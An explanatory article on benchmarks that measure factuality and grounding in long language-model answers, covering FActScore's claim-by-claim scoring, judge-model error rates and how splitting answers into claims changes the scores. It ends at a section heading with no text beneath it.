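# Benchmarks for long-form factuality and grounding in language model answers

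## What these benchmarks measure

A long-form factuality benchmark tests how accurate a language model is when it writes at length. Language models are the programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, Gemini and Claude. A long-form answer, such as a biography, an explanation of a disease or a summary of a contract, is at least a paragraph long and makes many separate factual statements. Researchers give a model a fixed set of prompts, check the statements in its answers against a body of text, and turn the results into a score. They use the scores to compare models or track progress over time.

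The best-known examples differ mainly in the text they check answers against. *FActScore* (Min, Krishna and colleagues, 2023) compares biographies with Wikipedia. SAFE, as described in *ElementCheck* (2026), runs web searches for each statement in an answer. *The FACTS Grounding Leaderboard* (Jacovi, Wang and colleagues, 2024) tests whether an answer relies only on a document that comes with the question.

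### Short answers and long ones

Grading is easiest when the answer is a name or a date. OpenAI's SimpleQA benchmark, introduced in *Measuring short-form factuality in large language models* (Wei, Nguyen and colleagues, 2024), therefore uses only questions with a single, indisputable answer. Its question writers could not ask where Barack and Michelle Obama met, because "Chicago" and the name of a law firm would both be right. They had to ask which city or which company. *The FACTS Leaderboard* (Cheng, Jacovi and colleagues, 2025) sets similar conditions for its short questions, including that the fact must not change over time.

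With questions like these, a grader only has to compare the answer with a reference answer and mark it correct, incorrect or not attempted. The last label is for abstention, where a model declines to answer or to commit to a claim. The grader still needs rules for answers that add a wrong claim to a right one. For example, one SimpleQA question is about which Dutch player scored from open play against Argentina at the 2022 World Cup. The reference answer is Wout Weghorst, and the grader marks an answer incorrect if it names him but also suggests that Virgil van Dijk scored, even with heavy hedging.

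A paragraph-length answer meets none of these conditions. A single sentence of a biography can have the profession right and the birthplace wrong, so a yes-or-no grade for the whole text would treat a biography with one error the same as one that is mostly invented. There is also no answer key, since two good biographies of the same person may include different facts and share almost no sentences. An answer can also fail by omission. For example, a summary of a drug trial can report the benefits accurately and leave out the side effects without making a false statement. Wei and colleagues left open whether accuracy on short questions carries over to long answers.

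### True of the world, or backed by the document

Jacovi and colleagues distinguish two senses of "factual": accurate with respect to a given context, such as a document in the prompt, and accurate with respect to outside sources and general knowledge. The first is grounding, which means that the supplied document supports everything the answer asserts. For example, a lawyer who pastes in a lease and asks how much notice the tenant must give wants the figure in that lease, even if other leases usually require a different one. The second sense applies when someone asks a chatbot when Google began and wants the true year.

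An answer can pass a factuality test and fail a grounding test, or the reverse. In an example from *The Map of Misbelief* (2025), the supplied document gives 2001 as the year of Google's founding and the model answers 1998, which is true but fails on grounding. An answer of 2001 would have passed on grounding but been false. *HalluLens* (Bang, Ji and colleagues, 2025) gives a more extreme example, a document that places the 2024 Summer Olympics on Mars. "Paris" is the wrong answer to a question about where the Games took place according to that document.

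True additions are harder to judge than contradictions. In *On Faithfulness and Factuality in Abstractive Summarization*, Maynez, Narayan and colleagues (2020) discuss an automatic summary of a news article about Zac Goldsmith's selection as a candidate for mayor of London. The summary gave the year of the election, 2016, which was correct but not in the article. Maynez and colleagues defend such additions when they improve the summary and it is still factual given the document and background knowledge. Jacovi and colleagues are stricter and do not allow the model to use any outside knowledge. The better rule seems to depend on the reader. Someone skimming the news benefits from having the year, but the lawyer with the lease has a problem if some of the terms in the answer come from other leases.

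Tests of world knowledge also compare text with text, because they can't check statements against the world directly. Min and colleagues say explicitly that they test whether a source users would trust supports a statement, and that they don't try to establish a single global truth. The two kinds of benchmark therefore differ mostly in where the evidence source, the text that serves as the standard, comes from. In a grounding test it is provided with the question, while in a test of world knowledge the designers choose it, usually Wikipedia or web search.

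### From an answer to a score

Most tests of world knowledge follow a common routine, which *Two-Level Meta-Rubrics for Evaluating Open-Ended Generation* (2026) calls decompose, search, verify. An invented case shows the steps. Suppose the prompt set includes a request for a short biography of Edda Varnholm, a botanist who never existed, and a model writes:

> Edda Varnholm was a Swedish botanist from Uppsala. She taught at Lund University from 1921 and published a flora of Gotland in 1934. The book won her a royal medal.

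The next step, claim extraction, splits the answer into short statements that each carry one piece of information, called claims or atomic facts. A language model normally does this. It also has to replace "she" and "the book" with names, a step called decontextualisation, because nobody can check "the book won her a royal medal" without knowing which book and which person it refers to. The three sentences yield eight claims.

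The system then looks up each claim in the evidence source, here an encyclopedia article about Varnholm. A judge model, which is a language model prompted to give verdicts, receives the claim and the evidence and labels the claim. Many schemes use only the labels "supported" and "not supported". *Beyond Precision* (Jafari, Allan and Iyyer, 2026) adds "contradicted" for claims that conflict with the evidence. The last column of the table shows whether each claim is actually true, information that no real evaluation has.

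| Claim | Encyclopedia article | Verdict | True? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Varnholm was Swedish | agrees | supported | yes |
| Varnholm was a botanist | agrees | supported | yes |
| Varnholm came from Uppsala | agrees | supported | yes |
| Varnholm taught at Lund University | agrees | supported | yes |
| Varnholm began teaching at Lund in 1921 | has 1924 | contradicted | no |
| Varnholm published a flora of Gotland | agrees | supported | yes |
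| Varnholm's flora of Gotland appeared in 1934 | has 1934, a misprint for 1936 | supported | no |
| Varnholm's flora of Gotland won her a royal medal | has nothing on a medal | not supported | yes |

Factual precision is the number of supported claims divided by the total number of claims, here 6/8, or 75%. The share of true claims is also 75%, but the six true claims are not the same as the six supported ones. The wrong publication date counted as supported because the article has it wrong too, and the medal did not because the article omits it. The judge model made no mistake in either case. If there were only two labels, the medal and the wrong starting date at Lund would get the same one. *Do Factuality Methods Make LLMs More Factual?* (2026) makes this point about evaluation by retrieval in general, where a true claim for which the search finds no support gets the same label as a false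 one.

Researchers use judge models because human grading is slow and expensive. These models add errors of their own, so researchers also have to measure a judge's false-pass rate, which is how often it accepts something it should have rejected.

The list format also loses information. *Two-Level Meta-Rubrics for Evaluating Open-Ended Generation* argues that a flat list of independent checks cannot express order or grouping. If the biography had put the medal before the book, each claim could still have passed.

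Precision also doesn't account for omissions. A model that wrote only "Edda Varnholm was a botanist" would score 100%. Factual recall is meant to measure omissions by calculating the share of the facts an answer should include that it does include. If a good short biography of Varnholm needs ten facts and the answer conveys four of them, recall is 40%.

Recall is harder to measure than precision because it requires a list of the facts a complete answer should contain, whereas precision only requires checking the claims the model made. Jafari and colleagues build this list by retrieving documents on the question and extracting facts from them, which they can also weight by importance. For questions about images, Cheng and colleagues have people write down the essential facts in advance. A simpler method sets a target number of supported claims and gives full recall to any answer that reaches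 it. Jafari and colleagues call this brittle when the target is based on how many claims models typically make, because the right number depends on the question and on how much detail the person wanted.

A model might also reply that it has no reliable information about Edda Varnholm. For an obscure person this may well be the best available answer, but it contains no claims, so its precision is undefined (zero divided by zero). Min and colleagues leave such abstentions out of the average, which lets a model raise its score by declining hard prompts. Other evaluations score them as zero, so an honest "I don't know" scores no higher than a page of false claims.

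Grounding tests can use the same routine, with the supplied document as evidence. FACTS Grounding instead has judge models assess the whole answer at once, and a single unsupported claim is enough for the answer to fail.

### Where the method comes from

Splitting a text into small units of content comes from research on summaries, which had long faced the problem that a text has no single correct summary. For *Evaluating Content Selection in Summarization* (2004), Nenkova and Passonneau collected several human summaries of the same news stories and marked the units of meaning that recurred in them, none longer than a clause. Each unit's weight was the number of summaries that included it. Of four summaries about the Lockerbie bombing, all four included the accusation against two Libyans, which therefore had a weight of four, and three dated the indictment to 1991, which had a weight of three.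 A new summary's score was the total weight of its units divided by the highest total possible for that number of units. Min and colleagues liken their atomic facts to these units but drop the weights, so a person's birthplace counts as much as the discovery that made them famous.

The closest precursors of these verdicts are the labels in fact-verification datasets. For *FEVER* (Thorne, Vlachos and colleagues, 2018), annotators wrote 185,445 claims by extracting and altering information from Wikipedia. Annotators then labelled each claim as supported, refuted or lacking enough information. For example, Wikipedia describes Shakira as a Colombian singer, but the guidance was to label "Shakira is Canadian" as "not enough information", since a person can hold two citizenships. The long-form benchmarks apply the same kind of check to claims from a model's own prose, rather than to single sentences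 that people wrote for the purpose.

The main influence on grounding tests is a standard called "attributable to identified sources", which Rashkin, Nikolaev and colleagues (2021) set out in *Measuring Attribution in Natural Language Generation Models*. A statement *s* meets the standard for a passage *P* if an ordinary listener would agree to the sentence "According to *P*, *s*". Their running example is a conversation about George Harrison's first solo album, in which the system replies "he was 25 years old". The reply can't be checked on its own, so the test applies to its meaning in context, that Harrison was 25 when *Wonderwall Music* came out. The source passage doesn't state his age, but it gives his date of birth, 25 February 1943, and the album's release date, November 1968. The statement passes because his age can be calculated from these dates.

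Human annotators apply the standard in two stages. They first decide, without seeing the source, whether they can understand the reply. Then they see the source and decide whether all of the reply follows from it. The reply fails if any part does not. Rashkin and colleagues deliberately avoid judging whether the source is right, and leave its quality to other measures. Jacovi and colleagues take their idea of a fully grounded answer from this work, so an answer can meet their definition and still be false if its document is wrong.

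### Errors, hallucinations and misinformation

Errors and hallucinations are different, though discussions of these benchmarks often use the words interchangeably. An error is a false statement about the world. A hallucination, as Bang and colleagues define it, is an answer that is inconsistent with the model's training data or with the text in the prompt. If a model whose training data ends in September 2023 names Tokyo as the latest Summer Olympics host after the Paris Games have taken place, it makes an error but does not hallucinate, because the answer matches what it learned. If it describes the collections of a Hong Kong bookshop that does not exist, it does both.

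Maynez and colleagues use "hallucination" differently, for anything in a summary that the source document does not support, even if it is true. *How Do Uncertainty Estimators Align with Hallucination Occurrence in LLMs?* (2026) traces how the definition changed as models moved from specific tasks to open-ended writing, and notes that the choice of definition affects what a benchmark measures. A hallucination rate is therefore hard to interpret without knowing which definition was used.

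"Misinformation" refers to information in circulation. Marchal, Gabriel and colleagues (2024), in *The Ethics of Advanced AI Assistants*, use it for false information generally, and reserve "disinformation" for false or misleading information spread to cause harm. Shao (2025), in *New sources of inaccuracy?*, defines misinformation as any content that contradicts the best available evidence, whatever its cause. Under either definition, a chatbot's false claim can be misinformation even if nobody meant to deceive.

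However, *Ethical and social risks of harm from Language Models* (2021) attributes the harm from false claims partly to what people do when they take a model's output to be correct. A wrong drug dose in an answer to a test prompt misinforms no one, but a parent who gets the same answer may act on it. Shao describes this as a difference between supply (how false statements arise) and demand (how people interpret and react to them).

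Long-form benchmarks measure what share of the claims in a model's answers to a fixed set of prompts lack support. How many false beliefs result also depends on what people ask, how often they check the answers, and what they pass on to others. Those effects are hard to establish even for older media. Marchal and colleagues report that researchers have yet to determine conclusively whether and how online misinformation shapes political beliefs.

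## How FActScore scores a biography

FActScore was the first complete pipeline for scoring long answers claim by claim. Min and colleagues built it in 2023 to measure the factual precision of biographies. In one version, people check every claim, and their verdicts serve as the standard. A second version uses language models to estimate those verdicts at a small fraction of the cost. Researchers nearly always report scores from the automatic version, so it matters how closely its estimates match the human verdicts.

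### The formula and its assumptions

FActScore starts from the factual precision of each answer *y*, written f(y). The score of a model *M* is an average over its answers:

> FActScore(M) = average of f(y) over the prompts that M answers

FActScore averages the scores of individual biographies, so a short biography counts as much as a long one. Suppose a model makes ten claims about one person, all supported, and forty about another, half of them supported. Its FActScore is 75%, although 30 of its 50 claims (60%) are supported. The average excludes prompts that the model declines to answer.

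Min and colleagues state three assumptions behind the formula: whether the source supports a claim is beyond debate, every claim matters equally, and the source does not contradict itself. They chose biographies and Wikipedia because together they come reasonably close to meeting these assumptions. Biographies consist mostly of specific, objective statements, and they cover many countries, professions and degrees of fame. Wikipedia has good coverage of people and is fairly consistent. These reasons apply to the first and third assumptions. The assumption of equal weight comes from earlier work on judging summaries, and nothing about biographies makes it more plausible. Min and colleagues accept that the method does not suit nuanced or debatable topics.

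### What the human checkers found

The human study covered 183 people with Wikipedia pages, spread evenly over five levels of fame and four world regions. Min and colleagues measured fame by page views and by mentions in Wikipedia. They sent the prompt "Tell me a bio of" followed by each person's name to InstructGPT and ChatGPT, both from OpenAI, and to Perplexity, a search engine that writes its answers with a language model.

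InstructGPT drafted the list of claims for each answer, and human annotators corrected it, splitting some claims in 18% of cases and merging some in 34%. A second group, freelancers with fact-checking experience who had passed a two-hour test, then labelled each claim "supported", "not supported" or "irrelevant". They could browse all of English Wikipedia but could not use their own knowledge or other websites. The work cost about $4 per answer.

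The "irrelevant" label covers two situations. In the first, a claim elaborates on another claim that is unsupported. For example, one biography credited the singer Ylona Garcia with a role in a television series. The checkers found no support for this, so the further claim that the series is a TV show became irrelevant. In the second, the text is about something else, as when a request for a biography of John Estes produced a sentence about the actor William Estes.

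| | InstructGPT | ChatGPT | Perplexity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prompts answered | 99.5% | 85.8% | 90.7% |
| Claims per answer | 26.3 | 34.7 | 40.8 |
| FActScore | 42.5% | 58.3% | 71.5% |

These results describe systems from late 2022 and early 2023, and they depend on two scoring choices. The first is to exclude prompts that the model declined. If those had counted as zero, ChatGPT's score would have been 50.0% and Perplexity's 64.9%. The second is to keep irrelevant claims in the denominator, which lowers the score. Perplexity often copied search results that had little to do with the person, and without those claims its score would have been roughly 85%.

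Accuracy fell steeply for less famous people. ChatGPT's score dropped from 80% for the best-known group to 16% for the most obscure. Perplexity's precision fell by half, even with access to a search engine. This was a surprise because earlier research on short questions had found that models with search coped well with obscure subjects.

All three systems also made more errors later in their answers. Min and colleagues suggest that this happens because biographies tend to open with facts that are common in training data, such as nationality and profession, and because an early mistake can lead to further mistakes. A benchmark of short answers would miss errors caused by earlier mistakes.

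Min and colleagues examined 30 of Perplexity's unsupported claims to find out why a system with search still made so many errors. In 13 of them, a sentence in Wikipedia contradicted the claim, sometimes over a single word. For instance, Perplexity's answer called the baseball player Eric Hacker pitcher of the year, when he had been pitcher of the week. Seven were claims that Wikipedia would probably have mentioned if they were true, such as an actress's role in a film that her page doesn't list. Five were subjective, often because Perplexity had copied a journalist's praise as if it were fact. Three were the annotators' mistakes. Perplexity's citations were no guide to accuracy, since 36.0% of supported sentences and 37.6% of unsupported sentences had one.

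### How firm the human verdicts are

Two annotators independently labelled a tenth of the data. They agreed on 96% of claims from InstructGPT, 90% from ChatGPT and 88% from Perplexity. Min and colleagues judged that about 70% of the disagreements were inherently debatable, contrary to the first assumption. One was over whether Gerhard Fischer was an inventor. The title of his Wikipedia article calls him one, but someone else had invented the metal detector decades before he patented it. Another was over whether Chadwick Boseman, an actor who produced one music video, was "a producer". Such cases are uncommon in biographies, but agreement was lowest for the most accurate system. As the obvious errors disappear, a larger share of the remaining ones may be matters of judgement.

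Wikipedia's coverage also limits FActScore. Min and colleagues took 30 unsupported claims from ChatGPT's biographies of obscure people and searched the whole web for each. They found support for three, including one that gave the title of a memoir by Hibo Wardere, a campaigner against female genital mutilation. This suggests that gaps in Wikipedia lower a model's score only slightly.

Later work suggests that the effect of relying on Wikipedia can be larger. In 2026, *Do Factuality Methods Make LLMs More Factual?* reused 495 of the FActScore prompts and checked the same claims twice, once against web search and once against the person's Wikipedia article. For the small open model Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, precision was 35.1% with web search and 14.0% with Wikipedia. Wikipedia supported only two fifths of the claims that web search supported, and changing the source also changed the ranking of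 the models.

Part of that gap comes from the checking procedure. The 2026 pipeline was automatic and used only short passages from one article, while the original annotators could follow links. Two people audited a sample of its Wikipedia verdicts, and they confirmed only 78% of the rejections on which they agreed. *An Analysis of Multilingual FActScore* (Vu, Krumdick and colleagues, 2024) measured the effect of the single-article limit with human annotators, using biographies in Spanish, Arabic and Bengali. Scores rose by about three points on average when annotators could use the whole Wikipedia in that language instead of just the person's page. The one-page limit therefore explains some of the gap, but probably not most of it.

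### High scores for bad biographies

Even if every fact is judged correctly, a biography can score well and still serve its reader badly. Min and colleagues give the example of an answer about Mary I of England. It says that she was queen from July 1553, that she was the daughter of Henry VIII and Catherine of Aragon, that she lost her place in the succession after her father annulled the marriage, and that her half-brother Edward VI became king in 1547. These statements are accurate, so precision is high. But the answer omits how Mary returned to the succession and became queen, which is what a reader would most want to know after learning that she was excluded.

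The formula does not account for that omission. Min and colleagues left recall to future work and recommended that anyone reporting a FActScore also report how often the model declined to answer and how many claims it made per answer. Neither number would have revealed the omission about Mary I, because a longer answer could have left out the same episode.

Checking claims one at a time can also give a high score to a biography that mixes up people who share a name. *Merging Facts, Crafting Fallacies* (Chiang and Lee, 2024) gives an example in which a Llama model wrote a biography of a "Dick Hanley" who was born in 1936 and died in 1970. The birth year belongs to a swimmer and the death year to an American football figure. Wikipedia supports each claim for at least one Dick Hanley, so the biography scores 100%, although no such man existed.

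Chiang and Lee collected 500 ambiguous names and gave models search results that mixed up the people who shared each name. They then rescored the answers under a stricter rule: claims that a reader would take to be about one person must all be supported by one person's article. Scores fell by 8 to 16 points for the two open models whose answers people annotated. The original procedure is less exposed to this error than the example suggests, because its prompts come from specific Wikipedia pages and its automatic version searches only that person's page.

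### Four ways to automate the verdict

The automatic version keeps InstructGPT's claim lists without human corrections and gives the verdicts to a judge model. Min and colleagues compared four ways of reaching a verdict:

- **No context.** The judge sees the claim followed by "True or False?" and has to rely on its memory.
- **Retrieval.** A search tool first picks five passages from the person's Wikipedia page, and the judge reads them before answering the same question.
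- **Nonparametric probability.** A different kind of model hides each word of the claim in turn and estimates, from the Wikipedia text, how likely the hidden word is. The claim passes if the average probability is above a threshold.
- **Retrieval plus nonparametric probability.** The claim passes only if both of the previous methods accept it.

The word-by-word method helps when a judge's prior beliefs override the evidence. For example, one claim was that the architect Samuel Oboh is Nigerian. The judge accepted this even when given retrieved passages, apparently because of his name. The word-by-word method rejected it because a passage calls him a Canadian architect.

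Min and colleagues tested all four methods with Inst-LLaMA, a version of Meta's small LLaMA model trained to follow instructions, and also tried ChatGPT as a judge. Their main measure, the error rate, is the gap between the estimated score and the human one. The table gives the estimated scores, with the error in points in brackets.

| Method | InstructGPT | ChatGPT | Perplexity |
|---|---|---|---|
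| Human annotators | 42.5 | 58.3 | 71.5 |
| Random guessing | 50.0 (7.5) | 50.0 (8.3) | 50.0 (21.5) |
| Inst-LLaMA, no context | 49.6 (7.1) | 50.5 (7.8) | 36.8 (34.7) |
| Nonparametric probability | 57.3 (14.8) | 72.0 (13.7) | 72.9 (1.4) |
| Inst-LLaMA, retrieval | 56.6 (14.1) | 75.4 (17.1) | 71.6 (0.1) |
| Inst-LLaMA, retrieval plus probability | 41.1 (1.4) | 58.7 (0.4) | 61.6 (9.9) |
| ChatGPT, retrieval | 47.6 (5.1) | 65.1 (6.8) | 72.3 (0.8) |

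Min and colleagues report an error rate below 2%, but that figure depends on choosing the best method separately for each system. The combined method comes within 1.4 points of the human score for InstructGPT and ChatGPT but is off by 9.9 points for Perplexity, and no method stays below 2 points of error for all three. Someone evaluating a new model has no human score to show which method is most accurate, so Min and colleagues advise running both the combined method and ChatGPT with retrieval. Both methods rank the three systems correctly.

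### Why a small error can hide many wrong verdicts

A poor judge can have a low error rate because its wrong acceptances and wrong rejections can largely offset each other. For example, a judge that flips a coin for every claim will give any model a score of about 50%. InstructGPT's true score was 42.5%, so random guessing is off by only 7.5 points, about half the error of Inst-LLaMA with retrieval.

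Real judges benefit from the same effect. Min and colleagues also use an F1 score to measure how well each method identifies individual unsupported claims. The score combines the share of rejected claims that lack support with the share of unsupported claims that the judge rejects. On ChatGPT's biographies, the combined method had an F1 of 70.5 out of 100, but its overall estimate was off by only 0.4 points.

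We can roughly estimate the judge's mistakes from these figures. About 41 of every 100 claims in ChatGPT's biographies lacked support. For the F1 to be 70.5 and the total nearly exact, the judge must have wrongly accepted about 12 of those 41 claims and wrongly rejected about 12 of the other 59. It was therefore wrong on about 24 of every 100 claims, and its false-pass rate on unsupported claims was about 29%.

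ChatGPT with retrieval was better at judging individual facts, with an F1 of 80.2. The same arithmetic gives about 15 mistakes in 100, 11 of them wrong acceptances and 4 wrong rejections. Because wrong acceptances outnumbered wrong rejections, its estimate was 6.8 points too high, a larger error rate than the other judge's even though it made fewer mistakes.

The balance also depends on how accurate the model under test is. Suppose a judge accepts a share *a* of unsupported claims and rejects a share *b* of supported ones. For a model whose true precision is *s*, the estimate will be:

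> estimate = s × (1 − b) + (1 − s) × a

The mistakes cancel only if *s* × *b* equals (1 − *s*) × *a*. With the combined method's error rates on ChatGPT (*a* = 12/41 and *b* = 12/59), that happens when precision is close to ChatGPT's own 58%. At the same error rates, a model with a true precision of 71.5%, like Perplexity, would get about 65%, and one with 95% would get about 77%. Perplexity's actual estimate was only 61.6%, so the judge must also have made more mistakes on its text. This is a serious weakness for a benchmark that is still used after newer models replace the ones it was tuned on, because a fixed judge will underestimate the precision of the best new models the most.

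Errors also offset one another across whole biographies. In *Multi-FAct*, Shafayat, Kim and colleagues (2024) rebuilt the pipeline with the open model Mistral-7B and compared its scores with human ones for 44 of ChatGPT's biographies. The average error was 1.4 points, but the standard deviation was 12.8 points, so errors of ten points or more on a single biography were common. The automatic scores also varied about half as much as the human ones, so the pipeline made good and bad biographies look more alike than they were.

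Vu and colleagues found a similar pattern in other languages, and none of the judges they tested was consistently reliable. GPT-3.5 overestimated scores in Spanish and Arabic and came close to the human score in Bengali, even though its accuracy on individual claims was lower in languages with fewer resources. GPT-4 overestimated scores in all three languages, and Google's Gemini Pro underestimated them.

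An average over hundreds of biographies can rank models correctly despite the judge's mistakes, if the judge treats all the models alike. The same verdicts are much less suitable for telling a reader which sentence to distrust, or for rewarding a model claim by claim during training, because individual mistakes don't cancel out in those uses.

### Thirteen writers compared

Min and colleagues used the automatic version to score biographies of 500 more people, written by twelve language models and by human writers. Paying people to check the 6,500 texts would have cost about $26,000. These rows come from the page for their software, which lists the scores from the two estimators they recommend.

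| Model | ChatGPT with retrieval | Inst-LLaMA, combined method | Claims per answer | Prompts answered |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 73.1 | 59.9 | 60.8 | 88.2% |
| ChatGPT | 71.6 | 60.4 | 37.0 | 84.2% |
| Alpaca 65B | 55.6 | 46.3 | 17.1 | 100.0% |
| InstructGPT | 52.8 | 41.7 | 27.7 | 99.8% |
| Alpaca 7B | 39.7 | 36.5 | 17.4 | 100.0% |
| Vicuna 7B | 38.9 | 36.9 | 45.6 | 91.0% |
| StableLM 7B | 17.3 | 16.3 | 38.0 | 66.6% |

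The human-written biographies averaged 29 claims and scored well above every model. Larger versions of the same model scored higher, as with Alpaca, an open model built on LLaMA. Models of similar size could still have very different scores.

The extra columns show differences between models that their FActScores don't. GPT-4 and ChatGPT had nearly the same precision, but GPT-4 declined fewer prompts and made far more claims. By the ChatGPT-based estimate, GPT-4 averaged about 44 supported claims and 16 unsupported ones per answer, compared with 26 and 11 for ChatGPT. StableLM declined a third of the prompts and still had the lowest score, so abstaining did not guarantee a good one.

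The two estimators' scores have a correlation of 0.99, but they differ by 13 points on GPT-4 and disagree about whether it beats ChatGPT. The high correlation means that the estimators largely agree on which models are better, but it doesn't establish how accurate any model is. A FActScore from one estimator therefore can't be compared directly with a FActScore from the other.

The software's settings can also affect the scores. By default, it lowers the score of answers with fewer than ten claims, a penalty not in the formula above, and it checks for abstentions only if the user turns that on. The software costs about $1 per 100 sentences to run.

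### Open versions

The original software depends on commercial models to extract claims, and the LLaMA weights behind its cheaper judge are now hard to obtain. Both make scores harder to reproduce. In *OpenFActScore*, Lage and Ostermann (2025) rewrote the pipeline so that any model on Hugging Face, the main website for sharing open models, can extract or judge claims. They also moved the instructions into system prompts, the standing directions that newer chat models expect.

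They tested four open models at each step against the original human data. As extractors, Google's Gemma and the fully open Olmo produced claims closest in meaning to the human-edited ones. Qwen did worst, apparently because it wrote out its reasoning along with the claims. As judges, the models had these results:

| Judge | InstructGPT | ChatGPT | Perplexity | Sum of errors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
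| Human annotators | 42.5 | 58.3 | 71.5 | |
| Gemma | 48.8 | 60.0 | 67.3 | 12.2 |
| Llama 3.1 | 45.3 | 56.7 | 62.5 | 13.4 |
| Qwen | 42.8 | 49.7 | 52.6 | 27.8 |
| Olmo | 67.1 | 78.4 | 82.4 | 55.6 |

Qwen's score was within 0.3 points of the human score for InstructGPT but off by 18.9 points for Perplexity. If it had been tested on InstructGPT alone, it would have seemed the best judge of the four. Gemma and Llama 3.1 also tended to compress the range of scores, and they underestimated the most accurate system by the most, as one would expect from a judge with fairly constant error rates.

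Lage and Ostermann chose Olmo for extraction, because its training data is public, and Gemma for verdicts. They ran this pair on the existing biographies by ten of the models. The resulting scores had a correlation above 0.99 with those from each of the original estimators, and they put the models in the same order as the ChatGPT-based estimator did. However, the scores were much lower. GPT-4 scored 50.1%, compared with 73.1% and 59.9% from the original estimators, and ChatGPT scored 46.5%, compared with 71.6% and 60.4%.

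Lage and Ostermann do not isolate the cause of the drop. The new extractor seems a more likely cause than Gemma's verdicts alone, because Gemma had slightly overestimated ChatGPT's score when it judged human-edited claims. Lage and Ostermann had tested extraction by matching each of Olmo's claims to the most similar human one, which can fail to detect claims that Olmo omitted or repeated. Either error would change the score, because its numerator and denominator both come from the list of claims.

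## Splitting an answer into checkable claims

An extractor can change the factual precision of the same answer, raising it by splitting a supported statement into three claims or lowering it by splitting a false one that way. Researchers have therefore proposed many other ways to split an answer since FActScore appeared.

### From text to a list of claims

In most methods, a program splits the answer into sentences, and a language model turns each one into a list of claims, guided by instructions and a few worked examples. FActScore's extractor receives only the sentence, so it can't replace pronouns with names. *VERISCORE* (Song, Kim and Iyyer, 2024) gives the example of a biography of the actor Lanny Flaherty, from which FActScore extracted "His notable film credits include The Game." FActScore can still verify this claim because it checks claims only against that person's Wikipedia page,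 but a web search needs the name.

Newer methods supply the missing context in several ways. SAFE extracts the claims first, then rewrites each one using a separate prompt that includes the whole answer. VeriScore, by Song and colleagues, extracts and rewrites claims in one prompt, which includes up to three sentences before the target sentence, one after it, and the question if there was one. *Distill and Align Decomposition for Enhanced Claim Verification* (Magomere, Kochkina and colleagues, 2026) uses two sentences on each side. Its model must find the checkable content, rewrite the sentence so that it stands alone, and note relations such as cause or attribution before splitting it.

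Some systems also remove duplicates. *CREDENCE* (Tran, Mai and Le, 2026) converts each claim into a vector, a list of numbers that represents its meaning, and drops one of any two claims whose similarity is 0.92 or more. In one example, a sentence about Einstein yields a claim about special relativity and another about his Nobel Prize. Their similarity is 0.41, so both stay, and the program replaces "He" in the second with Einstein's name. A threshold like this catches rewordings but may miss a claim that follows from another. SAFE extracted such claims from one sentence about Napoleon's house on St Helena: that Longwood House is a place, that it is a Napoleonic museum, and that it is one of the best such museums.

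Recent claim extractors rarely misstate what an answer says. For *Fine-Grained Uncertainty Quantification for Long-Form Language Model Outputs* (2026), two people checked 410 claims from 15 answers and found one that misrepresented the answer and 13 that made no sense on their own. *VetScore* (2026) reports problems in 11 of 120 splits of veterinary answers, and correcting them hardly changed the scores. Most differences between methods come from how finely they split an answer and how much context they add to each claim.

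### One sentence, three scores

The invented biography of Edda Varnholm contains the sentence "She taught at Lund University from 1921 and published a flora of Gotland in 1934." The encyclopedia article says she started at Lund in 1924 and agrees with the rest. The table shows three ways to split the sentence.

| Split | Supported | Not supported | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coarse | Varnholm published a flora of Gotland in 1934 | Varnholm taught at Lund University from 1921 | 1/2 (50%) |
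| Fine, without context | She taught at a university; She taught at Lund University; She published a book; The book was a flora; The flora covered Gotland; The flora appeared in 1934 | She began teaching in 1921 | 6/7 (86%) |
| With context | Varnholm taught at Lund University; Varnholm published a flora of Gotland; Varnholm's flora of Gotland appeared in 1934 | Varnholm began teaching at Lund University in 1921 | 3/4 (75%) |

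With the coarse split, the correct employer earns no credit because the date in the same clause is wrong. The fine split counts claims that add nothing, since anyone who published a flora published a book. It is also unreliable because its claims contain pronouns. A web search for "She began teaching in 1921" could find another woman who did, and precision would rise to 100%.

Adding context can also cause errors. Suppose the rewriting step produced "Varnholm, who taught at Lund from 1921, published a flora of Gotland". A strict judge would reject this because of the date, even though the claim was meant to test only the book. Wanner, Van Durme and Dredze (2024), in *DnDScore*, describe a similar case, in which "He was a director" turns into a claim that Quentin Tarantino was an influential director of the 1930s. They give the judge both versions and ask it to judge only the short one, using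 the longer one as background.

### The same biographies under different splits

In *A Closer Look at Claim Decomposition*, Wanner, Ebner and colleagues (2024) tested how much the method of splitting text into claims matters. They applied different extraction methods to the same FActScore biographies, which twelve models had written about 500 people. The number of claims per biography that followed from the original sentences ranged from 20.0 to 42.3 depending on the method, with about 32 for FActScore's own prompt. The choice of method also changed the FActScores.

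Wanner and colleagues prefer the method that produces the most claims that follow from the text, on the grounds that it captures more of the text's information and separates it better. Their own method, based on Bertrand Russell's logical atomism, had the highest count. Under this method, each claim should state one property of one thing or one relation between two things. However, counting claims this way also rewards needless splitting.

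Their example of what can go wrong is the sentence "Charles Babbage was a French mathematician, philosopher, and food critic." Babbage was English and was not a food critic. If an extractor returns "a French mathematician" and "a philosopher and food critic", both claims are false and precision is 0%. If it returns "French", "mathematician", "philosopher" and "food critic" as separate claims, two of the four are true and precision is 50%. An extractor could also add the claim that Babbage was an engineer, which is true but not in the sentence. This would raise the model's score for something it didn't write.

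The DnDScore experiments used the same biographies and varied the order of the steps as well as what the judge saw:

| How the claims were made | What the judge saw | Claims per biography | Average score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Split only | short claim | 43.5 | 33.0% |
| Split, then add context | claim with context | 43.5 | 46.0% |
| Add context, then split | resulting claim | 45.5 | 44.6% |
| Both in one step | claim with context | 36.0 | 47.7% |
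| Split only | short claim and original sentence | 43.5 | 41.5% |
| Split, then add context | short claim and version with context | 43.5 | 46.4% |
| Add context, then split | resulting claim and sentence with context | 45.5 | 61.5% |
| Both in one step | short claim and version with context | 36.0 | 51.6% |

The scores differ by up to 28.5 points for identical texts. These biographies have no human verdicts, so the experiment can't show which score is closest to the truth. It also used FActScore's small LLaMA-based judge, which makes many mistakes on individual claims. Some of the spread may come from the judge's poor handling of pronouns, and a stronger judge might reduce the spread.

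Repeated claims were common but had little effect on the average scores, including the highest. If every sentence receives context before the split, the same background fact can come out several times. For example, a claim that Tarantino is an American filmmaker appeared for two different sentences. To check whether repetition explained the highest score, Wanner and colleagues repeated the test with a filter called Core, which keeps only claims that are informative and not repeated. Core removed between 38% and 52% of the claims, but no average changed by more than four points, and the highest score only fell to 59.2%.

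### How much context a claim needs

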